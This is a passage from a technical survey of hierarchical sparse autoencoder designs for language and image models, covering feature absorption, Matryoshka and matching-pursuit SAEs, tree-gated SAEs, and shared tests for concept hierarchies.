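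The first feature may not match the parent exactly. Zhang and colleagues note that proving that it does would need a further assumption, for example about how the data are centred. Under that assumption, nested training slightly favours the kind of merging in which only the parent remains. For example, when two children are present at once, using the parent alone gives a lower loss once the penalty per active feature passes a threshold, and that threshold is half what it is in a standard SAE.

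Protection against absorption also requires a size boundary between the parent and child features. If the smallest size is 2,048 and both features are among the first 2,048, no term in the loss includes one without the other, so absorption still lowers the loss. Choosing new random sizes for each batch would spread the boundaries out, but did no better than fixed sizes in tests on Gemma-2-2B.

Soft absorption can occur even with a boundary. If the animal feature fires at $1-\delta$ on dog inputs and the dog feature supplies the rest, the error of the first feature alone rises from 1 to $1+\delta^2$. The L1 penalty falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$, which outweighs the added error when $\delta$ is small, so a little soft absorption still lowers the total loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grandien and colleagues also found soft absorption in Matryoshka SAEs that had no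 L1 penalty.

### Results on artificial data and language models

*Learning Multi-Level Features* first tests the design on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a tree, where a child occurs only with its parent. Inputs contained 1.23 concepts on average, and each SAE had 20 features. In the standard SAE, a parent feature stopped firing whenever one of its children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true ones with only small errors. The training method alone can therefore change activation coverage from near zero to near one on the same data.

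The researchers then studied a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the corresponding feature no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a separate feature for each name but also had a general feature that still fired on both.

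For Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 65,536 features and five nested sizes, starting at 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE compared with a BatchTopK SAE as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time. At higher L0 values, feeding the reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions by about the same amount for both designs.

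The benefit depends on how much weight the small sizes get. With three nested sizes instead of five, the language model's predictions degraded less, but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but predictions and interpretability became much worse. Weighting each size by the number of features it adds also improved predictions but increased absorption.

The design showed no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the true state of the board is known. Its features described the board about as well as those of other SAEs at low L0, and somewhat worse above an L0 of about 150. The researchers suspect they did worse there because 150 active features is already a large number for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions.

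Nested training also changes how often features fire, which affects any count of joint firings. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 features, about 22 of the 32 active features on an average token came from the first 2,304, and only about 3 from the last 18,432. The average firing rate was therefore about 1% in the first group and 0.016% in the last. By chance alone, an early feature would fire on about 60 times as many of a late feature's tokens as another late feature would. A rule that makes the more frequent feature the parent would almost always choose the early one, whether or not their concepts are related.

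### Balancing absorption against hedging

The smallest set in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so it suffers from hedging. In the example, this would mix a little of "dog" into the animal feature. Concepts that are merely correlated can blend in the same way, so nested training may prevent some missing links but create some false ones.

Chanin and colleagues observe that the two errors have opposite signs. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, and absorption subtracts some. They therefore give each nested size its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss, so that the errors can cancel:

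$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. If every weight is 1, this is a normal Matryoshka SAE, and if only the full size has a nonzero weight, it is a standard SAE.

The test used artificial data with one parent feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The SAE had one inner set, which contained a single feature. With a weight of zero on that set, the parent feature showed absorption, and with a very high weight it showed hedging. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE recovered the four concepts almost perfectly.

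For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five set sizes and made each weight a fixed multiple of the next larger size's weight. With a multiple of 0.75, which gives the smallest set a weight of about 0.32, the SAE beat a standard SAE and a normal Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting and on two tests of how well features isolate concepts, and absorption stayed low. But larger weights gave better results on one test of how well an SAE isolates misleading correlations, and they couldn't fully explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child, since the right weight differs between features.

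### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka SAE for a different design. Theirs nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. For each input, the SAE ranks all its features by strength and reconstructs the input several times, from the strongest $k_1$ features, then the strongest $k_2$, and so on, with the $k$ values doubling:

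$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are either uniform or larger for smaller $k$. The ranking of features changes from input to input, so no feature has a fixed place early in it.

This loss doesn't discourage absorption in the way that nested dictionaries do. In the smallest case, the absorbed solution reconstructs a dog input perfectly from its single strongest feature, whereas the faithful one needs two. A level with $k=1$ therefore rewards absorption, and a level with $k=2$ favours neither solution. Grandien and colleagues still found that this design makes specific features fire with general ones more consistently than nested dictionaries do. This may be because most of its levels allow hundreds or thousands of active features, so a parent and child can usually both be active.

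The resulting codes can be very dense. On CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, an SAE with 6,144 features and larger weights for small $k$ left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, but about 17% of its features, or over 1,000, were active on each image. At that density, when one feature is active, an unrelated one would also be active about 17% of the time by chance. Researchers can keep fewer features after training, and Grandien and colleagues kept the strongest 64 before counting co-activations.

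Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for a hierarchy by rebuilding each input from more and more of its strongest features. Their SAE's reconstruction kept improving, while that of TopK SAEs stopped improving much soon after the number of features they were trained with. This shows that one SAE can work at many levels of sparsity, but it doesn't establish a hierarchy, because a strong feature needn't be more general than a weak one. The method also runs the decoder several times per input during training.

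### Matching pursuit

The matching pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, has no separate encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a TopK SAE that selects its features one after another instead of all at once. It encodes an input as follows:

1. Subtract a learned constant from the activation. The result is the first residual $r$, the part still to explain.
2. Compute the inner product of $r$ with every decoder direction and select the feature $j$ with the largest one.
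3. Add $d_j \cdot r$ to the value of feature $j$.
4. Replace $r$ with $r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, or until the residual is small enough.

If $d_j$ has length one, the new residual is perpendicular to it:

$$d_j \cdot \big(r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j\big) = d_j \cdot r - d_j \cdot r = 0$$

The squared length of the residual also falls by $(d_j \cdot r)^2$ at every step, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces these properties to a 1993 paper on matching pursuit by Mallat and Zhang. The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recently selected direction, but in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

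The method aims at a structure that *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$ in a hierarchy, the condition is

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \ell(i) \ne \ell(j)$$

Features on the same level may overlap, so "dog" and "cat" can have similar directions, but both must be perpendicular to "animal". The researchers present this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but it is stricter. Park and colleagues' theorem makes a parent perpendicular to the difference between the child and the parent, while this definition also makes "animal" perpendicular to unrelated features on other levels, such as "oak". The definition also doesn't specify which child belongs to which parent.

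### How matching pursuit changes co-activation

Once matching pursuit selects a feature, it is less likely to select similar ones. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.8, and their inner products with the input are 1.0 and 0.9. A TopK SAE that ranked features by these values could easily select both. Matching pursuit selects the first, which reduces the second's inner product with the residual to $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, so some other feature will probably be selected next.

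Whether a parent fires with its child therefore depends on how the SAE stores the child. If the dog feature points along $c$, the part that distinguishes dogs from other animals, both features fire on a dog input and the coverage is 1. If it points along $p+c$, as in absorption, it explains the whole input in one step, so the animal feature doesn't fire and the coverage is 0. Both SAEs have learned the same two concepts, but in the second, the overlap between "dog" and "animal" appears only in the feature directions, not in the co-activation counts.

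This fits the empty co-activation graph that Grandien and colleagues got for MP-SAE on CLIP. The same procedure produced one parent feature and its children on image patches from a Gemma 4 model.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* measures the effect with the Babel function, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one feature and a given number of others. By this measure, MP-SAE's features overlapped more than those of standard SAEs across the whole dictionary, but less among features active on the same input. MP-SAE therefore learns many similar features but rarely uses them together. The pattern was the same for image models and for the language model trained on children's stories.

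The researchers also measure how varied the combinations of active features are. If $Z$ contains the code for each input as a row, and $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big)$$

Effective rank is 2 for two equally strong features that never fire together and 1 for two that always fire together at equal strength. For image models, the effective rank of MP-SAE grew steadily with the number of features used per input, while that of standard SAEs soon levelled off. The researchers interpret this growth as a sign of hidden modular structure. But features that fired independently would also have a high effective rank, and child features that always fire with their parents would lower it. On the language model, the effective rank rose at first and then fell, which the researchers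 attribute to growing redundancy.

### What matching pursuit recovers

The main evidence that MP-SAE finds hierarchies comes from another artificial tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When directions on the same level had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, MP-SAE recovered every direction and activation. At 0.6 it recovered some of the similarities within a level, and at 0.9 it lost these but mostly kept the levels apart. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs mixed parents into their children at every correlation. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this only in some runs, and even then made siblings' directions point slightly away from each other.

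With uncorrelated directions, however, the standard SAEs still activated the right features, and absorption only made the parents fire too weakly. Counting joint firings would have found the true links, unlike in the Matryoshka paper's artificial tree, where the parents stopped firing altogether.

The comparison also gave MP-SAE two advantages. The other SAEs had to average 1.36 active features per input, while MP-SAE could keep adding features until the residual was small, which reduced the pressure to merge concepts. Only MP-SAE had tied weights, which were enough to recover the true concepts in an earlier experiment with as many features as concepts. Testing a standard SAE with tied weights would show how much of MP-SAE's success comes from selecting features one by one.

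On real images, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity in all four models tested, including CLIP and DINOv2. When trained on CLIP embeddings of both photographs and captions, standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for each, while many MP-SAE features responded to both. This could help find parent-child links, because a parent feature that fires only on photographs can never fire with a child feature that fires only on captions.

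Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good hierarchy, though. In *Tree SAE*, MP-SAE reconstructed GPT-2 Small's activations best but had more absorption than a TopK SAE. MP-SAE also compares the residual with every feature at each step, so the 64 steps that Grandien and colleagues used take roughly 64 times as much computation as a standard encoder, unless the software reuses earlier results. Because matching pursuit picks the best feature at each step without looking ahead, a poor first choice can affect all the later ones.

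### Finding the parents afterwards

None of these designs records which features are related, so researchers still need coverage, masked cosine similarity or another measure to link them. Nested dictionaries provide a rough order, since a parent is more likely to be in an earlier group than its child. In the 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B, requiring the parent to be in an earlier group would reduce the candidate pairs from about 2.1 billion to 1.4 billion. It would also miss every pair within one group, and every pair whose child is common enough to be in an earlier group than its parent.

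MP-SAE selects features in a different order for each input, starting with the feature that best matches it. On a picture of a corgi, the first feature could be "corgi", "dog" or "grass".

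## Training with an explicit tree of features

Unlike Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, some designs build the links between features into the SAE. In the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues and in the *Tree SAE*, a child feature can fire only when its parent does. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the similarly named HSAE, which lets parent and child fire separately but adds a penalty for mismatches between them. These trees are easy to read off after training, but co-firing becomes harder to interpret because the training now produces some of it.

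### Tree-structured sparse coding

The rule that a child needs its parent is older than SAEs. Sparse coding represents a signal as a weighted sum of a few entries, called atoms, from a dictionary. It has no encoder and instead searches for the best weights for each signal. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arrange the atoms in a tree and require that

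$$\alpha_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_k \neq 0 \ \text{ for every ancestor } k \text{ of } j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of atom $j$. Searching through all the patterns that obey this rule is usually too slow, so they use a penalty that favours such patterns:

$$\Omega(\alpha) = \sum_j \omega_j\, \lVert \alpha_{T(j)} \rVert$$

Here $T(j)$ is the group containing atom $j$ and all its descendants, $\alpha_{T(j)}$ contains their weights, and $\omega_j$ is a positive constant. An atom deep in the tree belongs to its own group and to the group of every ancestor, so using it raises several terms of the penalty. The penalty tends to set all the weights in a group to zero, which removes an atom together with its descendants.

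In the smallest case of absorption, the L1 penalty on a dog input is 2 when the "animal" and "dog" features both fire and 1.41 when an absorbing "dog" feature fires alone, so L1 favors absorption. If "dog" is a child of "animal" and every constant is 1, the tree penalty instead favors firing both features. It is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}+1 = 2.41$ when both fire and $1.41+1.41 = 2.83$ when the absorbing feature fires alone, because "dog" counts once for itself and once as a descendant of "animal".

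Jenatton and colleagues note that if the weights can't be negative, a parent's weight can end up at zero while its child stays active. This matters for SAEs because their values usually can't be negative.

They fixed the shape of the tree in advance and learned the atoms during training. They then compared trees with unstructured dictionaries at filling in missing pixels in 8 by 8 pixel patches of photographs. The tree reduced the error from 19.3 to 18.6 with half the pixels missing, and from 72.1 to 65.9 with 90% missing. It helped at every dictionary size they tried. The tree helped most when the most pixels were missing, which suggests that it matches something real about photographs. Coarse patterns tended to end up near the root and fine ones near the leaves.

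A tree of 13 topics trained on 1,714 papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS had lower topics that matched subfields such as neuroscience and optimization, but its root collected stopwords, the very common words that appear in every paper. An atom that takes part in every document covers all the others perfectly, just as a dense feature does in an SAE. In another test, distinguishing posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a religion newsgroup, the tree did about as well as an unstructured dictionary, and its only advantage was that people could read it more easily.

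### H-SAE: a small SAE under every feature

Muchane and colleagues start from Park and colleagues' theory, in which a specific concept is a general one plus a refinement. They give the general concept to a top-level feature and the refinements to a small SAE that belongs to that feature, called an expert. An H-SAE processes an activation in four steps:

1. A normal TopK encoder selects the 32 strongest top-level features.
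2. For each of these, a matrix projects the activation into a small subspace that belongs to the feature.
3. The feature's expert encodes the result with its own child features and keeps only one of them.
4. Another matrix projects the expert's output back to full size, and the H-SAE adds it to the reconstruction.

The complete reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K(x)} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\, x) \Big)$$

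where $K(x)$ is the set of active top-level features, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $V_j$ and $U_j$ are the matrices that project down and back up. Each expert has either 16 children in four dimensions or 64 children in eight.

The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.1\, \lVert x-\hat{x}_{top} \rVert^2 + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{ortho} + 0.001\, \mathcal{L}_{1}$$

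The second term is the error of the top-level features alone. Without it, they could act only as switches for their experts. $\mathcal{L}_{ortho}$ discourages the encoder row of one top-level feature from responding to the decoder direction of another. Muchane and colleagues hoped this would reduce redundancy, but they aren't sure that it does. Its clearest effect was to keep dead features, which never fire, well under 1% of the total. The last term is a small L1 penalty.

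The experts add 262,144 child features but little computation, because the H-SAE runs only 32 experts at a time. Activations in Gemma 2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so an encoder with 16,384 top-level features needs about 38 million multiplications per token. Projecting into and out of 32 four-dimensional subspaces adds another 0.6 million, an increase of less than 2%.

### What H-SAEs learn from a language model

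Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 children per expert, an H-SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard TopK SAE that needs four times the computation. The comparison slightly favours the H-SAE because its code can have more nonzero values. Both designs select 32 top-level features per token, but the H-SAE can then add 32 children, for a total of up to 64. The children are tightly restricted, but they still add values to interpret.

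On the first-letter test, H-SAEs had less absorption than standard SAEs, and it rose more slowly as the SAEs grew wider. They also had fewer duplicate features for different languages. Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. We calculate from their results that the English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 in the H-SAE and 4.4 in the standard SAE. The top-level features therefore seem somewhat more general than the features of a standard SAE.

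The trees mix several kinds of relation. A feature for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which is a proper taxonomy. A feature for marriage has children for marriage, engagement and divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford. The children of an airport feature include US airports, airport size and the literal token "airport". On a token about the creator of the Smurfs, the H-SAE used a feature for comic books and a separate feature for words that sound like "pay", whose child for the token "Pey" is related to it by spelling rather than meaning.

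An expert keeps exactly one child, so two children of the same parent can never fire together. The design therefore guarantees the low co-activation between siblings that O'Neill and colleagues treated as a sign of a real hierarchy. An expert keeps a child even when none fits, which explains faint joint firings like the one on "Bayesian".

The gate prevents a child from replacing its own parent, but a top-level feature for corgis could still absorb part of one for dogs. The gate also doesn't control how much a parent and child each contribute to the reconstruction. The main reconstruction error is the same whether the parent or the child supplies most of their shared direction, and the term that favours a strong parent has a weight of only 0.1. In H-SAEs for image models, Grandien and colleagues still found soft absorption, with parent and child strengths poorly correlated.

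### HSAE: parents as the sum of their children

Luo and colleagues build their tree from feature splitting. They train four JumpReLU SAEs on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and link each feature to at most one parent in the next smaller SAE. Each SAE reconstructs the activations on its own, so a "dog" feature in a larger SAE has to supply the "animal" part too, whereas in an H-SAE it would only add what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

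Besides the usual loss for each SAE, every parent $i$ with a set of children $C(i)$ has a link loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{i} = \Big\lVert f_i(x)\,d_i - \sum_{j \in C(i)} f_j(x)\,d_j \Big\rVert^2$$

The link loss is zero when the parent's contribution equals the sum of its children's contributions. Suppose the parent's direction is $p$ and its "dog" child contributes $p+c$ on a dog input. If the parent fires at full strength, the link loss is $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1$, and if it doesn't fire, the link loss is $\lVert p+c \rVert^2 = 2$. Joint firing therefore reduces the loss, but only slightly, because the link loss has a weight of 0.01. A larger weight would align parents and children better but eventually make the reconstruction worse.

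When a smaller SAE reconstructs an activation during training, Luo and colleagues also replace a parent feature with the sum of its children at random, about 5% of the time. (The paper's text describes a 5% substitution rate, but its formula mistakenly reverses the proportions.) This trains the children to stand in for their parent.

Every 5,000 training steps, each feature moves to the parent it most resembles, except the 20% with the weakest resemblance, which get no parent. With 100 million activations in batches of 1,024, this reassignment happens about 19 times in a single pass through the data.

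To test the tree, Luo and colleagues predict that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does, and count how often this prediction is wrong. This count is called the Hamming distance. For layer 13 of Gemma-2-2b, with an L0 of 50 in each SAE, they got these results:

| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |
| Without random substitution | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
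| Every feature must have a parent | 24.0 |
| Links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| Without the link loss | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

The link loss clearly matters most. The benefit of leaving some features without a parent is harder to judge, because those features fit worst and removing them would probably improve the score even if training had changed nothing.

### How much of the co-firing comes from training

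Nothing in an HSAE forces a parent to fire with its child, so activation coverage can still vary. Luo and colleagues compared it with the coverage in separately trained SAEs that they linked afterwards in the same way:

| Model and layer | HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

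In layer 13 of Gemma, the separately trained SAEs reach a coverage of 0.66, and training the levels together adds only 0.11. The score for the separate SAEs is more useful evidence about the language model, because no link loss pushed their features to fire together. Some of that coverage still results from the method, which linked features with similar encoder directions, since such features tend to fire on the same tokens anyway.

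The result for Qwen3-4B is much weaker than those for Gemma. Luo and colleagues count it as a success because the HSAE beats the separate SAEs on this model too. But a parent that is inactive on about two thirds of its child's firings is only weakly linked to that child, and such a link would fall far short of the 0.75 threshold that Wittenmayer and colleagues use.

Luo and colleagues tried choosing parents in the HSAE by co-activation rates, by the cosine similarity of decoder directions and by that of encoder directions, and the resulting trees were about equally consistent. They use encoder directions because these are the easiest to compute. All three measures may find the same hierarchy, or the features may adapt to whatever links they get. The version with links fixed early supports the second explanation to some extent, since its distance of 24.2 is much closer to the full HSAE's than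 to the 36.1 of the separate SAEs. Training with random links that never change would help to decide between the two.

The trees often make sense. One root for time has a child for days and another for longer periods. The child for days has its own children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as mornings. Other links are looser, such as reading under a root for writing and language. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Max, evaluate 5,000 linked pairs, and it classified far more of them as parent and child than it did pairs from the separate SAEs. But they asked only whether one concept was a special case of the other, not which one, so the model could approve a link that pointed the wrong way.

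In plots of the model's activations, tokens that activate siblings lie close together, while tokens for an unrelated feature lie further away. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the hierarchy is present in the language model, but siblings share a parent because their encoder directions are similar, so the activations that trigger them should be similar even if the concepts aren't related. The finding that siblings fired together no more often than in the separate SAEs is more informative. Several copies of the same child firing at once could have satisfied the link loss, but that doesn't seem to have happened.

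The HSAE also reduced absorption, although Luo and colleagues hadn't designed it to. On a SAEBench score that is higher when there is less absorption, the HSAE scored 0.922 at 16,384 features and a separate SAE scored 0.844, so absorption fell by half, from 15.6% to 7.8%. At 2,048 features the separate SAE was slightly better, at 0.988 against 0.983. The other scores barely changed. At the largest size, for example, the HSAE explained 71.0% of the variance and the separate SAE 71.2%.

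### Tree SAE: gates, tiers and reallocation

The *Tree SAE* divides the features of a single SAE into two or four tiers. The two-tier version for GPT-2 Small has 6,144 features in the first tier and 18,432 in the second. Each feature has one parent in an earlier tier, and the SAE sets the feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive. A root node that is always active can be the parent of any feature that should be able to fire regardless of whether other features are active.

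The main loss is the Matryoshka loss with the tiers as its nested sizes, so the new parts are the gate and the recorded links.

The researchers use a simplified model to explain why a gate needs this loss. It has one concept, a parent and a child, and the two decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. If the parent's direction has a cosine of $S_p$ with the concept and the child's has a cosine of $S_c$, then at the best strengths the two losses are roughly

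$$\mathcal{L}_{standard} \approx 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{tree} \approx 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

| | $S_p$ | $S_c$ | Standard loss | Tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent represents the concept alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a standard loss, a gate could put any child under any parent without increasing the loss. The tree loss is higher when the parent is unrelated to the child, which favours pairs that meet the reconstruction condition. But it is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept completely and the child contributes nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. A real parent has many children and can't match all their concepts at once, which probably keeps it general.

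A gate can also cause features to die, because the children of a parent that rarely fires receive little training. The Tree SAE therefore moves dead children to other parents, at first every 3,000 training steps. Each parent accumulates the training loss on the tokens where it fires, and the algorithm distributes the children so that the smallest loss per child is as large as possible. It assigns the children one at a time, each to the parent that would have the highest loss per child after receiving it. For example, if three parents have accumulated losses of 12, 6 and 3, and there are seven children to assign, the parents receive four, two and one, and each has a loss of 3 per child. This procedure is the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament.

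This keeps features alive, but it doesn't depend on what they mean. A child that fires stays under its parent, however poorly the two match. Parents that fire often also accumulate more loss and so get more children, which may be why the dense PCA feature has so many unrelated features under it.

In a four-tier SAE with an L0 of 32, 8% of third-tier features were dead without reallocation, and almost none were dead with it. For that comparison, the researchers trained every tier with an auxiliary loss that revives dead features by having them reconstruct the remaining error. In their main experiments, they used this loss only on the first tier, which improved reconstruction but left more dead features. Halfway through training, they moved the features that were still dead to the root. They list the many dead features as a limitation of the design, along with linked pairs that fail the reconstruction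 condition.

### How the Tree SAE compares with other designs

The researchers trained all the designs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same number of features. They gave each Tree SAE roughly the same number of active features per tier as the matching group in a Matryoshka SAE. For hierarchical pairs, they took 100 parents from the denser half of the features, found up to five likely children for each, and counted the pairs that met the reconstruction condition.

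| Tree SAE compared with | TopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass the test | more | more | more |
| Absorption | less | about the same | less |
| Composition | less | slightly more | less |
| Reconstruction | better | better | worse |

A Tree SAE reconstructs better than a TopK SAE, which is surprising because only the TopK SAE can use any combination of features. The gate may make encoding easier, because a "corgi" feature then only has to distinguish corgis from whatever else activates its parent, rather than from everything else in the text.

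The Tree SAE keeps its lead on hierarchical pairs whether researchers take the pairs from its tree or find them after training with masked cosine similarity. The tree is only slightly more accurate than the similarity measure. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the features that this training produces, and researchers could recover much of the tree from the features' activations.

In the same experiments, the form of masked cosine similarity that works best treats features as on or off, so it depends only on activation coverage. The version from *Learning Multi-Level Features*, which uses firing strengths and a multiplier, works worst. But the researchers compared these forms only on Tree SAEs, where the gate gives every linked pair perfect coverage, so the comparison may favour measures that resemble coverage.

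At 6,144 features, Tree SAEs had less splitting, absorption and composition than Matryoshka SAEs, but at larger sizes the two were about equal on these measures. Tree SAEs did better on hierarchical pairs at every size.

In one example, a parent that fires on adjectives before nouns has children for particular words, such as "subsequent" and "various". Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time on average, which the researchers see as a sign that each covers a different part of its parent's concept. But in the two-tier version with an L0 of 32, only about 6 of the 18,432 second-tier features fire on a given token, spread across the children of about 26 active parents. With so few active children, siblings would rarely fire together even if they covered their parents' concepts badly.

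### Coverage by construction

The three designs differ in what they force on the features and what they leave to training:

| | H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues | HSAE of Luo and colleagues | *Tree SAE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | two | four | two or four |
| What the design enforces | A child fires only with its parent, and siblings never fire together | Each feature has at most one parent, in the next smaller SAE | A child fires only with its parent |
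| What training encourages | Top-level features reconstruct the input alone | A parent equals the sum of its children | Earlier tiers reconstruct the input alone |
| What training learns | The features | The features and the links | The features, and new links for dead children |
| Can a feature stay outside the tree? | No, although a top-level feature may make little use of its children | Yes, 20% of the candidates get no parent | Yes, directly under the root |
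| Coverage of linked pairs | 1 by design | 0.35 to 0.80 | 1 by design |

In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, perfect coverage is not evidence that the language model contains the hierarchy, because the gate produces perfect coverage whether or not it does. If we put a feature for taxes under a feature for birds, their coverage would also be 1.

If training continued, the pair might start to look sensible, because the tax feature would get a training signal only on tokens about birds and would gradually turn into something useful there, perhaps a feature for eagles. Jenatton and colleagues made this point about their own trees, writing that learned atoms "self-organize" to match the structure the penalty imposes. A sensible child shows only that the parent's tokens vary in some regular way. The variation could be in a subtype of the parent's concept, a particular word, the language of the text or the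 position in the sentence. A feature for any of these could reduce the error on those tokens, and the gate allows all of them.

A gate can also hide the errors that coverage normally reveals. Suppose a text mentions corgis on 100 tokens and the dog feature misses 30 of them. In an ordinary SAE, a good corgi feature fires on all 100, and the coverage of 0.7 shows that something is wrong with the parent. In a gated SAE, the corgi feature can fire only on the 70 tokens where the dog feature fires, so the coverage is 1. Other features have to reconstruct the remaining 30 tokens, and the counts for this pair don't include them.

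To find such errors, researchers need to know where the child's concept occurs without relying on the child feature. They could identify tokens about corgis with labelled text, or a probe trained on labelled examples, and measure how often the parent feature fires on them. Removing the gate and seeing where the corgi feature fires wouldn't be enough. Training didn't constrain its encoder on tokens where the parent is off, so the feature might fire on almost anything there.

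Coverage is still informative for pairs of features that the tree doesn't link. If "dog" and "animal" are both top-level features of an H-SAE, no gate connects them, so "animal" firing on nearly every "dog" token would count as evidence just as it would in an ordinary SAE. Coverage is also informative for a corgi feature in one expert and an "animal" feature at the top level, if researchers account for the tokens on which the gate keeps the corgi feature inactive.

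Reconstruction quality can also provide evidence, because a tree that doesn't fit the data should make reconstruction worse. On Jenatton and colleagues' photographs, the tree filled in missing pixels better than an unstructured dictionary did. For language models, researchers could train one Tree SAE as usual and another with random, fixed links and the same number of children per parent. If both reconstructed the activations equally well, the learned links would reflect the training more than the model.

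## How the methods compare on a common set of tests

Most researchers who designed these SAEs tested them with their own measures, so it is hard to tell which design gives the best hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues proposed the first shared set of tests. They list seven requirements for a concept hierarchy, define a score for each, and compare six kinds of SAE trained on the same images.

They define a hierarchy broadly. A child's concept only has to be a more specific property within the scope of its parent's, so "tennis" can be a child of "sport", and "tennis racket" a child of "tennis".

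### Seven requirements and their scores

| Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can recognise what the feature responds to |
| Abstractness | The child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble each other |
| Activation implication | When the child fires, so does the parent |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, the parent fires at least as strongly |
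| Frequent refinement | When the parent fires, at least one child usually does too |
| Conditional correlation | The parent fires more strongly when its children do |

The scores for the first three requirements use the image embeddings $e(x)$ that the encoder produces. For interpretability, Grandien and colleagues measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other:

$$s_m(i) = \frac{\sum_{k,l} \tilde f_i(x_k)\,\tilde f_i(x_l)\,\cos\big(e(x_k), e(x_l)\big)}{\sum_{k,l} \tilde f_i(x_k)\,\tilde f_i(x_l)}$$

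Here $\tilde f_i$ is the feature's strength, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If every embedding has length one, the score is the squared length of their weighted average. A feature that fires on similar images scores higher than one that fires on dissimilar ones.

The same score also measures specificity. A link from parent $p$ to child $c$ meets the abstractness requirement if $s_m(p) < s_m(c)$. The graph's score is the share of its links that meet this requirement. Random links would score 0.5.

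For sibling similarity, they average the embeddings of the 20 images that activate each child most, weighted by strength. The score is the mean cosine similarity of these averages $\bar e$ over all pairs of siblings:

$$s_{ss}(p) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \ne b \,\in\, C(p)} \cos(\bar e_a, \bar e_b)$$

where $C(p)$ is the set of the parent's children. The other four scores use only the activations:

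$$s_{ai} = P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active})$$

$$s_{ad} = P(f_p \ge f_c \mid \text{both active})$$

$$s_{rf} = P(\text{at least one child active} \mid p \text{ active})$$

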